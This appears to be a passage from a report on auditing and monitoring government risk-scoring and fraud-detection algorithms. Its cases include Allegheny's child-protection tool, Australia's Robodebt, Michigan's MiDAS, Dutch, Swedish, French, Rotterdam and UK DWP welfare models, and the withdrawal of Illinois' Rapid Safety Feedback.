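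A monitoring log has to cover every decision, including those that agree with the score, to be useful. For each decision, it should record the software version, the score on the screen, when the staff member first saw that score, the final decision and who made it. It should also keep a copy of the inputs the software used. Allegheny still had its live inputs, so the researchers could compare them with recalculated values and find the zeros.

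The log should also record the staff member's judgement from before they saw the score. Staff would find it tedious to enter this every time and would start to click through it, but asking in a random sample of cases would be enough to measure the tool's influence.

Staff should have to choose a reason from a short list whenever they depart from the score. Some reasons are a normal part of the job, such as "I know something that isn't in the records" or "the risk is real, but the family already has help". "The score doesn't fit the records" may indicate a software fault, so it should go straight to someone who can check the inputs. The agency should later add each case's outcome to see whether the staff or the tool was right more often.

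A log of overrides will still miss staff who don't run the tool. In late 2017, Allegheny's screeners were short-staffed and had too many calls, so they began sorting them by apparent seriousness before running the score. When some of the "not serious" calls were scored a week or two later, the tool rated them high-risk. Until then, they had no score to override. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to notice. It now tracks how long each call waits for a score.

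### Robodebt and the rulings nobody published

The people affected by a decision usually have a stronger reason than staff to challenge it, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little this can achieve. Although Robodebt calculated supposed debts by averaging incomes and did not score anyone's risk, it is relevant because so many people found the error.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for the next six months and truthfully reports no income. Robodebt divided the annual income in tax records by 26, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, and treated that amount as undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. If the student did not reply or could not prove otherwise, the government demanded money back, plus a 10% "recovery fee". The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

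The first warning came in December 2014, before the scheme began, when in-house lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The government went ahead with the scheme in 2015 without changing the law.

People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, it made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that the method itself was unlawful. The tribunal made these first-level decisions in private and did not publish them. Although the department knew about all of them, the person appealing usually knew only about their own case.

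The department never appealed the rulings against it to the second level, which usually publishes its decisions. Its lawyers found no legal error in the rulings, but the department kept using averaging on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it. In May 2018 an official advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The manager in charge of appeals told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that she had not read Carney's ruling and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That's true, but a simple count of the reasons the department lost would have drawn attention to averaging.

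In May 2019, the government cancelled the debt in the first Federal Court test case just before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide (University of Sydney, 2023). The case might otherwise have brought the issue into the open sooner, because an agency that settles its weakest cases keeps them out of the public record of its errors.

Complaints and staff warnings about Robodebt did not lead to a correction. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a volume of complaints in late 2016 and early 2017 that strained the complaints system. A whistleblower and another staff member took their concerns to the head of the human services department, who did not engage with them. When an acting head asked for legal advice on income averaging in January 2017, the permanent head had work on the advice stopped.

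The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry that same month. Officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over but falsely claimed that the scheme had since been adjusted. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that Robodebt was operating within the law, and both departments used his report to defend it for another two years. The inquiry was worse than no investigation, because it gave critics an official answer that was wrong.

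In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against a second official, who had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to it, including the former head of human services.

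The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials. The new tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he described these rules, thinks they would have led the old tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could still have tried to avoid a ruling by settling.

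### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to detect benefit fraud by looking for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could also decide, without any human check, that a person had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that some of these cases went back as far as 2007.

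Many people therefore did not know they needed to appeal. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice of the accusations, which prevented them from appealing in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud decision upheld. The auditor reported this in February 2016, six months after the agency had stopped letting the computer decide alone. Until then, appeal judges had been correcting the decisions one at a time. Lawyers who represented many claimants could see the pattern, and Bridge Michigan credits one of them, Steve Gray, who later became the agency's director, with exposing the flaws.

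The agency then began to review its own decisions. By late 2016 it had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Its full review ended in August 2017. The review covered more than 62,000 cases in which the person had not appealed, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

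Other reports of the same review give a reversal rate of 85%, which is also correct but covers only the 40,195 cases decided by computer alone. The agency reversed 44% of the other 22,589 cases, in which staff had some involvement. Human involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, staff had gone along with almost 10,000 accusations that the agency later withdrew.

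### Dutch parents who lost their appeals

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored high, so they had little chance of noticing a bad reason.

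The checks could ruin parents financially, because a parent who could not document a small part of their own contribution to the childcare bill might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Parents objected and appealed, but many lost because the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Anyone judging the tax authority by its court record would have thought it was doing well.

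Appeals could not expose the model either. Parents were challenging a demand for money and didn't know that officials might have picked them because of a score. A judge who found the paperwork incomplete had no reason to ask why officials had checked that family rather than another.

Two other warnings came in 2017. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families, and one of the authority's lawyers advised, in a memo not made public until 2020, that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Both warnings concerned families who had come under suspicion through their childcare agency, so the risk model might have kept running even if managers had acted at once. It took the Dutch data protection authority, which could demand to know the model's inputs, to establish in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

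### What the success rate of appeals measures

The share of appeals that succeed is easy to calculate, but it can be far higher or lower than the share of decisions that are wrong. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 fraud decisions and 200 of them (20%) are wrong.

| Situation | Wrongly accused who appeal | Rightly accused who appeal | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people are keener to appeal | 100 | 40 | 100 | 71% |
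| Notices don't reach most innocent people | 10 | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Innocent people appeal, but the court applies a harsh rule | 100 | 40 | 10 | 7% |

In the first case, the appeals make the agency look more than three times as bad as it is. In the second, they make it look twice as good, because the innocent people never learned they had been accused. The third resembles the Dutch case, where most appeals could fail even though people were treated unjustly.

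Michigan's figures show the first kind of bias. Fraud decisions failed in 92% of appeals, but the agency reversed only 70% of those that nobody had appealed. A manager could reasonably have suspected that people with strong cases were more likely to appeal, but would have been wrong to conclude that the unappealed decisions were mostly sound.

Figures that include people who never replied can instead understate errors. In early 2017, critics of Robodebt quoted a 20% error rate, based on the share of reviews that had ended without a debt. But if someone ignored the letters or couldn't find old payslips, the review ended with a debt and counted as correct.

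Appeals are much better at exposing a faulty rule than at measuring how often it does harm. Carney's ruling was about the method, which the department used on everyone, so one well-reasoned decision was enough to justify checking the whole scheme. A single successful appeal against a risk score is weaker evidence of a fault in the tool, because even a good tool is wrong about many individuals.

Appeals also reveal only scores that were too high. Nobody appeals a score for being too low, and a neglected child can't ask for a review when the county screens out the call about them. Most of Allegheny's wrong scores were too low.

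An agency could also use the random checks that correct for selective labels to measure its error rate properly. A small sample is enough when errors are as common as they were in Michigan. If the agency there had checked a random 50 of the first month's fraud findings by hand, it could have expected about 35 to be wrong.

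## How much access did auditors need to find the faults?

Checking 50 random decisions by hand takes little time, but the examiner needs the agency's permission to see the cases. Outside examiners' access has ranged from a public web page to the source code and the staff who maintain it. The table gives a real example for each level of access.

| What the examiner had | Case | What it could show | What it could not show |
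|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | OxRec's published formula | Which inputs count, and how much | That the probation service's software had swapped two formulas |
| Aggregate outputs | Sweden's model for parental benefit | Which groups the model wrongly flagged most often | Which inputs caused this |
| Test cases | The online calculator from OxRec's developers | The correct score for a set of answers | The score the probation service's software would give |
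| Individual-level data | Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield | How many predictions came true | Why so few did |
| Model and code | Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model | How each input changes the score | How staff used the scores |
| The running system, its history and staff | The Dutch inspectorate's OxRec investigation | All three coding faults, and that they dated from 2018 | How many real people got the wrong category |

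Test cases are useful only if they go into the right software. The calculator on the OxRec developers' website would have given reassuring answers.

The levels also don't always come together. An examiner may get the code without any case data, or the reverse.

### Sweden's outcomes and France's code

Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learning model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate for fraud. Parents get this benefit when they stay at home with a sick child. The agency would not explain how the model worked, saying this would help people cheat. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead got figures from a separate government inspectorate that had studied the model. The figures covered about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, including roughly 1,000 the agency had picked at random.

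The random cases were the valuable part because the model had not selected them. In 2024 the journalists reported that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. They could not tell whether the model used any of these characteristics directly or indirectly through other inputs, so they couldn't say how to fix the problem.

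France's national family benefits fund scores each household's risk of an overpayment, including one caused by an honest mistake, and sends inspectors to some of those with high scores. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code for two earlier versions of the scoring formula, but the fund withheld the version then in use. The group used the old versions to score invented families and found that having a low income, being unemployed and receiving the minimum income benefit all raised the score.

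The code showed what the formula did, but it contained no data on real families, so it couldn't show how many poor households the fund inspected or how often it found an overpayment. The fund could reasonably reply that people whose income changes from month to month make more mistakes on their forms. To judge that reply, an auditor would need inspection results, preferably including some from random inspections.

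### Rotterdam's model, twice examined

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud. The consultancy Accenture had helped build it. The city's audit office examined it first, and warned in 2021 that inputs such as a person's command of Dutch could bias its results.

Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model itself, with its 315 inputs, and the data from 12,707 past investigations that the city had used to train it. They changed one characteristic at a time, recalculated the score, and published the results in 2023. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could each move a person up the ranking.

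They also found a fault that would have been very hard to see from outside. Some inputs came from caseworkers' written comments, for example on how a client presented themselves. The software recorded only whether a caseworker had commented, so a compliment counted the same as a criticism. A list of inputs would not have revealed this, and a table of outcomes would have shown only that the model was inaccurate.

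The audit office raised the right concern two years before the journalists did, and with much less access. But a city can easily set aside a warning that an input "could" cause bias. The journalists had the model and data, so they could measure how much difference the input made.

### Britain's Universal Credit models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has disclosed details of its fraud model slowly and mostly under pressure. Since 2021 it has used machine learning to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the model scored around a million people in a year, and the department went to court to try to keep details of its data risks secret. The campaign group obtained internal analyses showing differences between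 groups in this model and several pilot tools.

In July 2025 the department published its own analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering a year of requests. The model sends those it rates as high-risk to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee gets a mixture of high-risk and control cases, without a risk rating and without knowing that the model made the referral, so there is no score to defer to. Many agencies could copy this feature.

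The analysis compares how often the model flagged each group and how often the flag was correct, meaning that the employee then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 times | 0.23 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
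| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |

(The figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks, since people of 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data.)

DWP treats a result as "good" if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. Couples pass because the model flags them less often than single claimants and is right about them less often. But a flag on a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be correct, so the model could still flag more honest couples than honest single claimants. If it flags 100 of every 10,000 single claimants, it flags 83 of every 10,000 couples. If 40% of the flags on single claimants are correct, about 10% of those on couples are, which leaves 60 honest single claimants and 75 honest couples flagged. If only 15% of the flags on single claimants are correct, the model flags 85 honest single claimants and 80 honest couples. The department published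 the ratios without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell which group has more honest claimants flagged per 10,000.

Flags for non-UK nationals are correct about as often as flags for UK nationals, but non-UK nationals are flagged 2.27 times as often, so honest non-UK nationals face a check more than twice as often as honest UK nationals. The department described its concerns about discrimination as minimal, partly because the median delay for a flagged request that staff approve is one day, but it promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

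The headline claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random check is also hard to interpret. The department compares flagged requests with a sample that combines high-risk and low-risk cases "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio could never exceed 2, because half the sample would be flagged requests. So the department presumably took the same percentage of each group. In that case, if 5% of all requests were fraudulent, 14.5% of flagged requests would be, and about six in seven flagged requests would be honest.

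Members of parliament got a different kind of evidence by asking about money. In December 2025 the department's top official wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more, but wrote that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The control cases should allow at least a rough estimate, unless there are too few.

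One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has seen more. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked at classified information, some of it on a visit to the department. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens with protected rights were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

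Only someone with inside access could establish the first statement. It is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, since a model can flag foreigners more often through other inputs. The second is harder to reconcile with that ratio, though the published figure combines EU citizens with all other foreigners. The IMA could not publish what it saw, so nobody else can check how it reached its conclusion.

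The department's use of models has been changing. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister told parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select people for a Targeted Case Review, a check on an existing Universal Credit claim. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the results by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It included no rates. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

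The October reply may have been literally true, because a case review is not a fraud investigation and the advances model refers requests to an employee first. But an MP who can only ask questions has to guess which terms the department uses, while an auditor who could ask for a list of every model in use or on trial would not.

### What the ACLU could test in Allegheny

Allegheny County gave outside critics unusually good access to its child-protection tool. It supplied the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that does statistical work for human rights organisations, with records of calls from 2010 to 2014. The records had names removed and included about 800 variables for each child. The county also provided the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of live data from early 2021. It did not provide the training data for Versions 1 and 3, so nearly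 all the results concern the updated Version 2.

The auditors first examined the practice of giving the whole family the highest child's score. This raises scores for everyone, and the developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of including at least one child who scores that high. Siblings share much of their family history, so the actual chance is lower.

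Under the county's rules, the tool would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The ACLU found that Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size, so family size does not explain the gap. The auditors also recalculated the tool's accuracy under six combinations of how to score a family and what to count as an outcome. The tool often appeared most accurate when they measured it child by child, as the county did.

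Next the auditors removed groups of inputs and retrained the model. Without juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell by the same amount when they instead removed the inputs that record whether someone has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits. Parents can do nothing to change these inputs. A jail record counts even if the charge never led to a conviction, and 65% of Black households had a jail record, compared with 40% of others.

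The auditors also found people in the data whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them. The data cover only public services, so a parent's visits to a private therapist would not appear.

The auditors needed both the weights and the individual records for these tests. With the weights alone, they could have seen that a jail record raises the score, but not how many Black families this affects or whether the model would rank families as accurately without the jail data.

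The case against these inputs is somewhat weaker than it looks from the AUC figures. AUC measures the whole ranking, but the high-risk rule applies only to the top, where two models with almost the same AUC can place different families. Removing the "ever" inputs also left most of the racial gap in place. Among referrals involving five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Retraining it without those inputs reduced the gap from 17.4 points to 15.6.

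*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, HRDAG's publicity piece for the project, lists race among the factors that feed into the score. But the audit does not identify race as an input, and traces the disparities to other inputs and to the way the tool combines scores.

### The county's reply and the developers' study

The auditors asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The county had earlier defended the tool as more accurate and "inherently more transparent" than its existing ways of making decisions. It later told the Associated Press that parents with disabilities may also need additional support and services. That is not a good answer, because a high score leads to an investigation that can end with a court removing the child, not just to an offer of help.

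A stronger defence is that screeners could already look up the same records. If the county took jail history out of the formula, screeners could still look it up and may give it too much weight. So it matters whether the county treated Black families better or worse before it had the tool.

Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to answer this by comparing the racial gap in the county's decisions before and after August 2016. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The researchers found that this gap fell by 31%, to between 7 and 8 points. Among calls with the same score, it fell by about half, from 6 points.

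For removals from home, the researchers added a third comparison, with abuse reports that the county must by law investigate whatever the score. If the racial gap had narrowed equally in those cases, something other than the tool would have been responsible. They estimate that the tool cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%, mostly among high-risk calls. They also found fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and white children, though they defined these by later removals, which are the agency's own decisions.

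The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The ACLU used old records to measure which families the tool would label high-risk if nobody intervened. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared what staff did with and without the tool's help. A tool can label Black families high-risk more often and still reduce the racial gap in how staff treat families, if staff treated similar families even less equally without it. The Rittenhouse study is more useful for deciding whether to keep the tool, and the ACLU study for deciding which inputs it should have.

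Neither study was likely to catch the fault that wrongly set some inputs to zero. The auditors' live data came from 2021, two years after the county fixed the fault, and Rittenhouse and colleagues used scores recalculated to avoid it.

The tool's developers, who co-wrote the second study, say the county did not commission it. But they had a stake in the result, and they had ten years of linked outcomes, while independent auditors had five years of older records. A county that wants to convince its critics could give both teams the same data.

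### Fraudsters, privacy and trade secrets

Agencies most often refuse access because they fear that fraudsters would learn to avoid detection. DWP officials told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. There is little evidence on this, partly because successful cheating is hard to observe. The fear is more plausible when people can change the inputs. A claimant can't change their age or number of past convictions to suit a formula, but someone inventing a claim for an advance can enter whatever details they like. There is therefore a reasonable case for not publishing the exact inputs and threshold of the advances model.

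The argument doesn't justify secrecy about error rates. Knowing that flags on couples are seldom correct might encourage a few fraudsters to pose as couples, but the department has already published that ratio. Publishing the underlying percentages would help auditors a great deal while telling fraudsters little more. Random checks also make cheating less rewarding, since even a perfectly disguised claim can still be sampled. Secrecy also carries legal risks. In 2020, a Dutch court objected to the lack of transparency when it ruled against the government's SyRI fraud-detection system.

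Some officials defend unequal flagging. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". A tool that flagged every group equally often might be useless if fraud were concentrated in some of them. That is a reason to publish how often the flags are correct, so that outsiders can tell useful targeting from prejudice.

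Privacy is a better reason to be careful with individual records than to withhold a model, because a formula's weights usually contain no personal data. Removing names offers limited protection when a file has 800 variables about each family, since someone who knows the family might still recognise them. An agency can instead let auditors work on its own computers and take away only totals.

Privacy can also prevent an agency from checking its own tool. DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, because the response rate to its optional equality questions among the people flagged was below the 70% it requires. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department could instead confidentially survey a few hundred randomly chosen claimants and focus on getting most of them to reply.

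Trade secrets are a particular problem in the United States, where state agencies buy many of their tools. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a study for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, found that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep technical details private. This can leave the agency and the person affected without the information they need to correct an error. In several states, Deloitte's unemployment system screens applications using proprietary code and data tables, and sometimes rejects them without human review. Thomson Reuters offers its fraud-detection product to 42 states, so one hidden fault could affect many people.

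People who find a mistake in their own assessment may be unable to show that it mattered if the formula is secret. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, noticed a wrong answer on his form for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, after the parole board turned him down. He couldn't see how the tool weighted each answer, so he couldn't show how much the wrong one had raised his score. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, with warnings, although the vendor kept the formula secret.

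An agency can do a lot of monitoring without the vendor's code. The news organisation ProPublica didn't have the COMPAS formula, but it calculated error rates by race by comparing scores with later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Florida. An agency can also run reference cases without the code if someone knows what the answers should be. It could reasonably insist on a contract that lets it keep every score and its inputs, submit test cases and show the results to an independent auditor. It should also have the right to a confidential inspection of the code if a test fails.

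Vendors are not always to blame. DWP built its advances model without a third party, and still keeps most of the technical details secret.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

A state auditor can get access without relying on an agency's goodwill. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the national government's spending and performance, published a review of nine algorithms government bodies were using. They ranged from simple decision rules to a police system that forecast where crime would happen. The auditors assessed governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics.

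Only three of the nine audited algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their forecasting system for bias, and several other bodies had weak controls over who could access the software or data. These weaknesses could let a wrong decision go unnoticed, though they don't prove that any decision was wrong.

The Court's main advantage was that it could choose what to examine. Journalists and campaigners usually look for tools that already have a bad reputation or that affect a group they represent. This is sensible when time is limited, but it leaves dull tools unexamined. OxRec was not among the nine tools the Court examined, although the probation service had by then been using its swapped formulas for four years.

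It is also unclear whether a review of this kind would have found the swap. An auditor who asked for evidence of software testing would have learned that the service did too little of it, but not that the scores were wrong. A broad review could recalculate the scores for perhaps ten cases per tool at little extra cost.

### What a public register adds

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use, with a description of each. At best, an auditor, journalist or defence lawyer can use it to learn that a tool exists and whom to ask about it. Many tools are still missing from these registers. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed the national government in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems and found about 5% of them in the Dutch register.

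Britain's register grew quickly after the government made publication mandatory for its departments in 2024. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) counted 125 entries in April 2026, all but nine added since the start of 2025. The requirement is still not law. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, pointed out that people can challenge a refusal under the Freedom of Information Act, but have no such route when a department uses the Act's exemptions to leave parts of a register entry blank.

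DWP's entry for its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared in December 2025 with 17 fields withheld. Some of these, such as the model's architecture and training data, might conceivably help a fraudster, but withholding others, such as the version number, is harder to defend. DWP has promised to retrain the model, and when it does, outsiders will need the version number to know whether the 2025 fairness figures still describe the model in use.

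An entry can also be complete and misleading. The three Dutch probation organisations updated their OxRec entries in February 2026, two on the day before the service suspended the tool and one four days after. The latest, the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, gives the tool's status as "in development". It describes the choice of sums and weights as scientifically based, which is true of the formula the researchers published. It omits the swapped formulas and the wrong weight for drug misuse, and still lists all three organisations as using the tool.

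The agency writes its own entry, using a form that mainly covers how the tool is meant to work. Three more fields would make it much more useful for monitoring: the date someone outside the development team last tested the live software, a link to the results, and a list of known faults with their start and end dates. An agency could leave these blank too, but an auditor who saw a blank next to "last independent test" would at least know where to start.

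## Who stopped these tools, and on what grounds?

A tool with a known fault stays in use until someone decides to withdraw it, and the reason they give in public often differs from the fault that others have documented. The inspectors who found OxRec's errors could only advise the probation service, which paused the tool seven months later. Chicago's police stopped using their list when a federal grant ran out.

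### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The widest survey of withdrawals is *Automating Public Services*, from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples and ran keyword searches of news reports, government documents and organisations' websites, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 of the cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

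The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision, an average of 2.4 per system.

| Factor | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
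| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason, but an official can doubt a tool without having tested it. "Legal action" includes legislation, and nine of its 19 cases were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Facial recognition accounts for 17 of the 61 systems, so the totals describe public-sector automation in general more than risk tools. None of the ten categories is routine monitoring by the deployer, though some of the 31 cases involving doubts about effectiveness may have begun that way.

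Agencies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use. Critical or investigative media coverage played a part in 17 of those cases, and a government review or legal challenge played a part in 18. Another nine systems ended after a pilot, and three ended during development. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums.

The study can't show how often each factor stops a tool, because its search was more likely to find some kinds of withdrawal than others. Suppose agencies quietly drop 100 tools after routine checks and another 100 after press exposure. If a keyword search finds 10 of the first group and 50 of the second, it will look as if 83% of withdrawals followed press exposure, when the true share is half. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and say they partly wanted to learn what the public could easily find. They also had no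 list of tools still in use, so nobody can tell from their data what share of tools agencies cancel, or whether the cancelled tools were worse than those still in use.

### How a campaign becomes a decision

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 systems that critics had tried to stop, of which 24 had been abandoned in at least one place and 16 had not. They describe six phases of abandonment: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Pittsburgh, for example, tried out a predictive policing tool for over a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then filed a records request and learned that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. The city later abandoned the tool.

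In most of the 24 cases, the organisation that built or used the system chose to stop, and few organisations explained why. Courts and regulators could force a reluctant owner to stop, but this took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' home care.

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products such as chatbots were dropped faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Systems that other work depends on were also harder to drop. Both findings suggest that public-sector risk tools will take a long time to stop, because the people scored rarely see the score and the agency has built its procedures around it.

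Johnson and colleagues based these conclusions on a close reading of the cases, not a statistical test. They chose cases with plenty of public documents and counted a system as abandoned only if its owner stopped it because of actual or potential harm. A police force that dropped a useless but harmless tool to save money would not count. The researchers also suspect that some owners had financial reasons they never made public.

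### Six withdrawals compared

| Tool | Who decided | Official reason | Documented fault | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois, 2017 | New agency director | It was not predicting the bad cases | Misleading percentages, faulty records | Caseworkers, child deaths, reporters |
| Safety at Screening Tool, Oregon, 2022 | Agency managers | A fairer process would replace it | None published | An unpublished internal analysis, and press reports about another tool |
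| LASER offender list, Los Angeles, 2019 | Police chief | The force drops programmes without results | Inconsistent use, poor records | Campaigners and the inspector general |
| PredPol, Los Angeles, 2020 | Police chief | Pandemic budget | Effect on crime unknown | Inspector general, a year earlier |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | District court | Breach of the right to private life | Nobody outside could check it | A lawsuit by campaigners |
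| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | City alderman | Disappointing pilot | New bias, no gain over caseworkers | The city's own pilot |

Only Amsterdam's decision clearly rested on a check that the deployer had planned.

### Illinois: children with a "100%" risk

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback to score children reported to its hotline. Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, ran the tool with the company Mindshare Technology. Staff saw each score as a percentage chance that the child would die or suffer serious injury within two years. More than 4,100 children scored 90% or higher, and 369 scored 100%, according to figures that the Chicago Tribune obtained through a records request and Miller (2017) quotes in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died in April 2017 after at least ten investigations,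 did not have a high score.

In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, said that the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much" and ended the $366,000 programme, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The percentages can't have been right. If they had been, at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) counted 108 deaths, from all causes, in the 2017 financial year among children whose families had recently been involved with the child welfare system. The comparison is rough because that figure leaves out serious injuries, but managers could have used it to spot the problem long before the two years were up.

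Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child matched past victims, not that the child would be harmed. It said the wording on the state's portal was confusing and had been corrected as soon as someone pointed this out. A child can closely match past victims and still be unlikely to become one. Suppose 200 of 150,000 children become victims, and 4,100 children fit a profile that covers 180 of the 200. Then 90% of victims fit the profile, but only 4.4% of the children who fit it become victims.

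That imaginary tool would still help staff decide whose case to review first, because a child who fits the profile has about 33 times the average risk. It would also miss 20 victims, and newspapers would probably report their deaths. So a few missed deaths are weak evidence that a tool ranks children badly. The department needed to count how many of all the children who died or were seriously injured had received high scores, but Walker's public explanation included no such count.

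The state's records were another problem. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) mentions data-entry errors, missing information and the erasure of reports that investigators had classed as unfounded. Eckerd Connects also blamed data errors. The department seems to have partly agreed, since it considered seeking a legal change that would let it keep records of unproven allegations.

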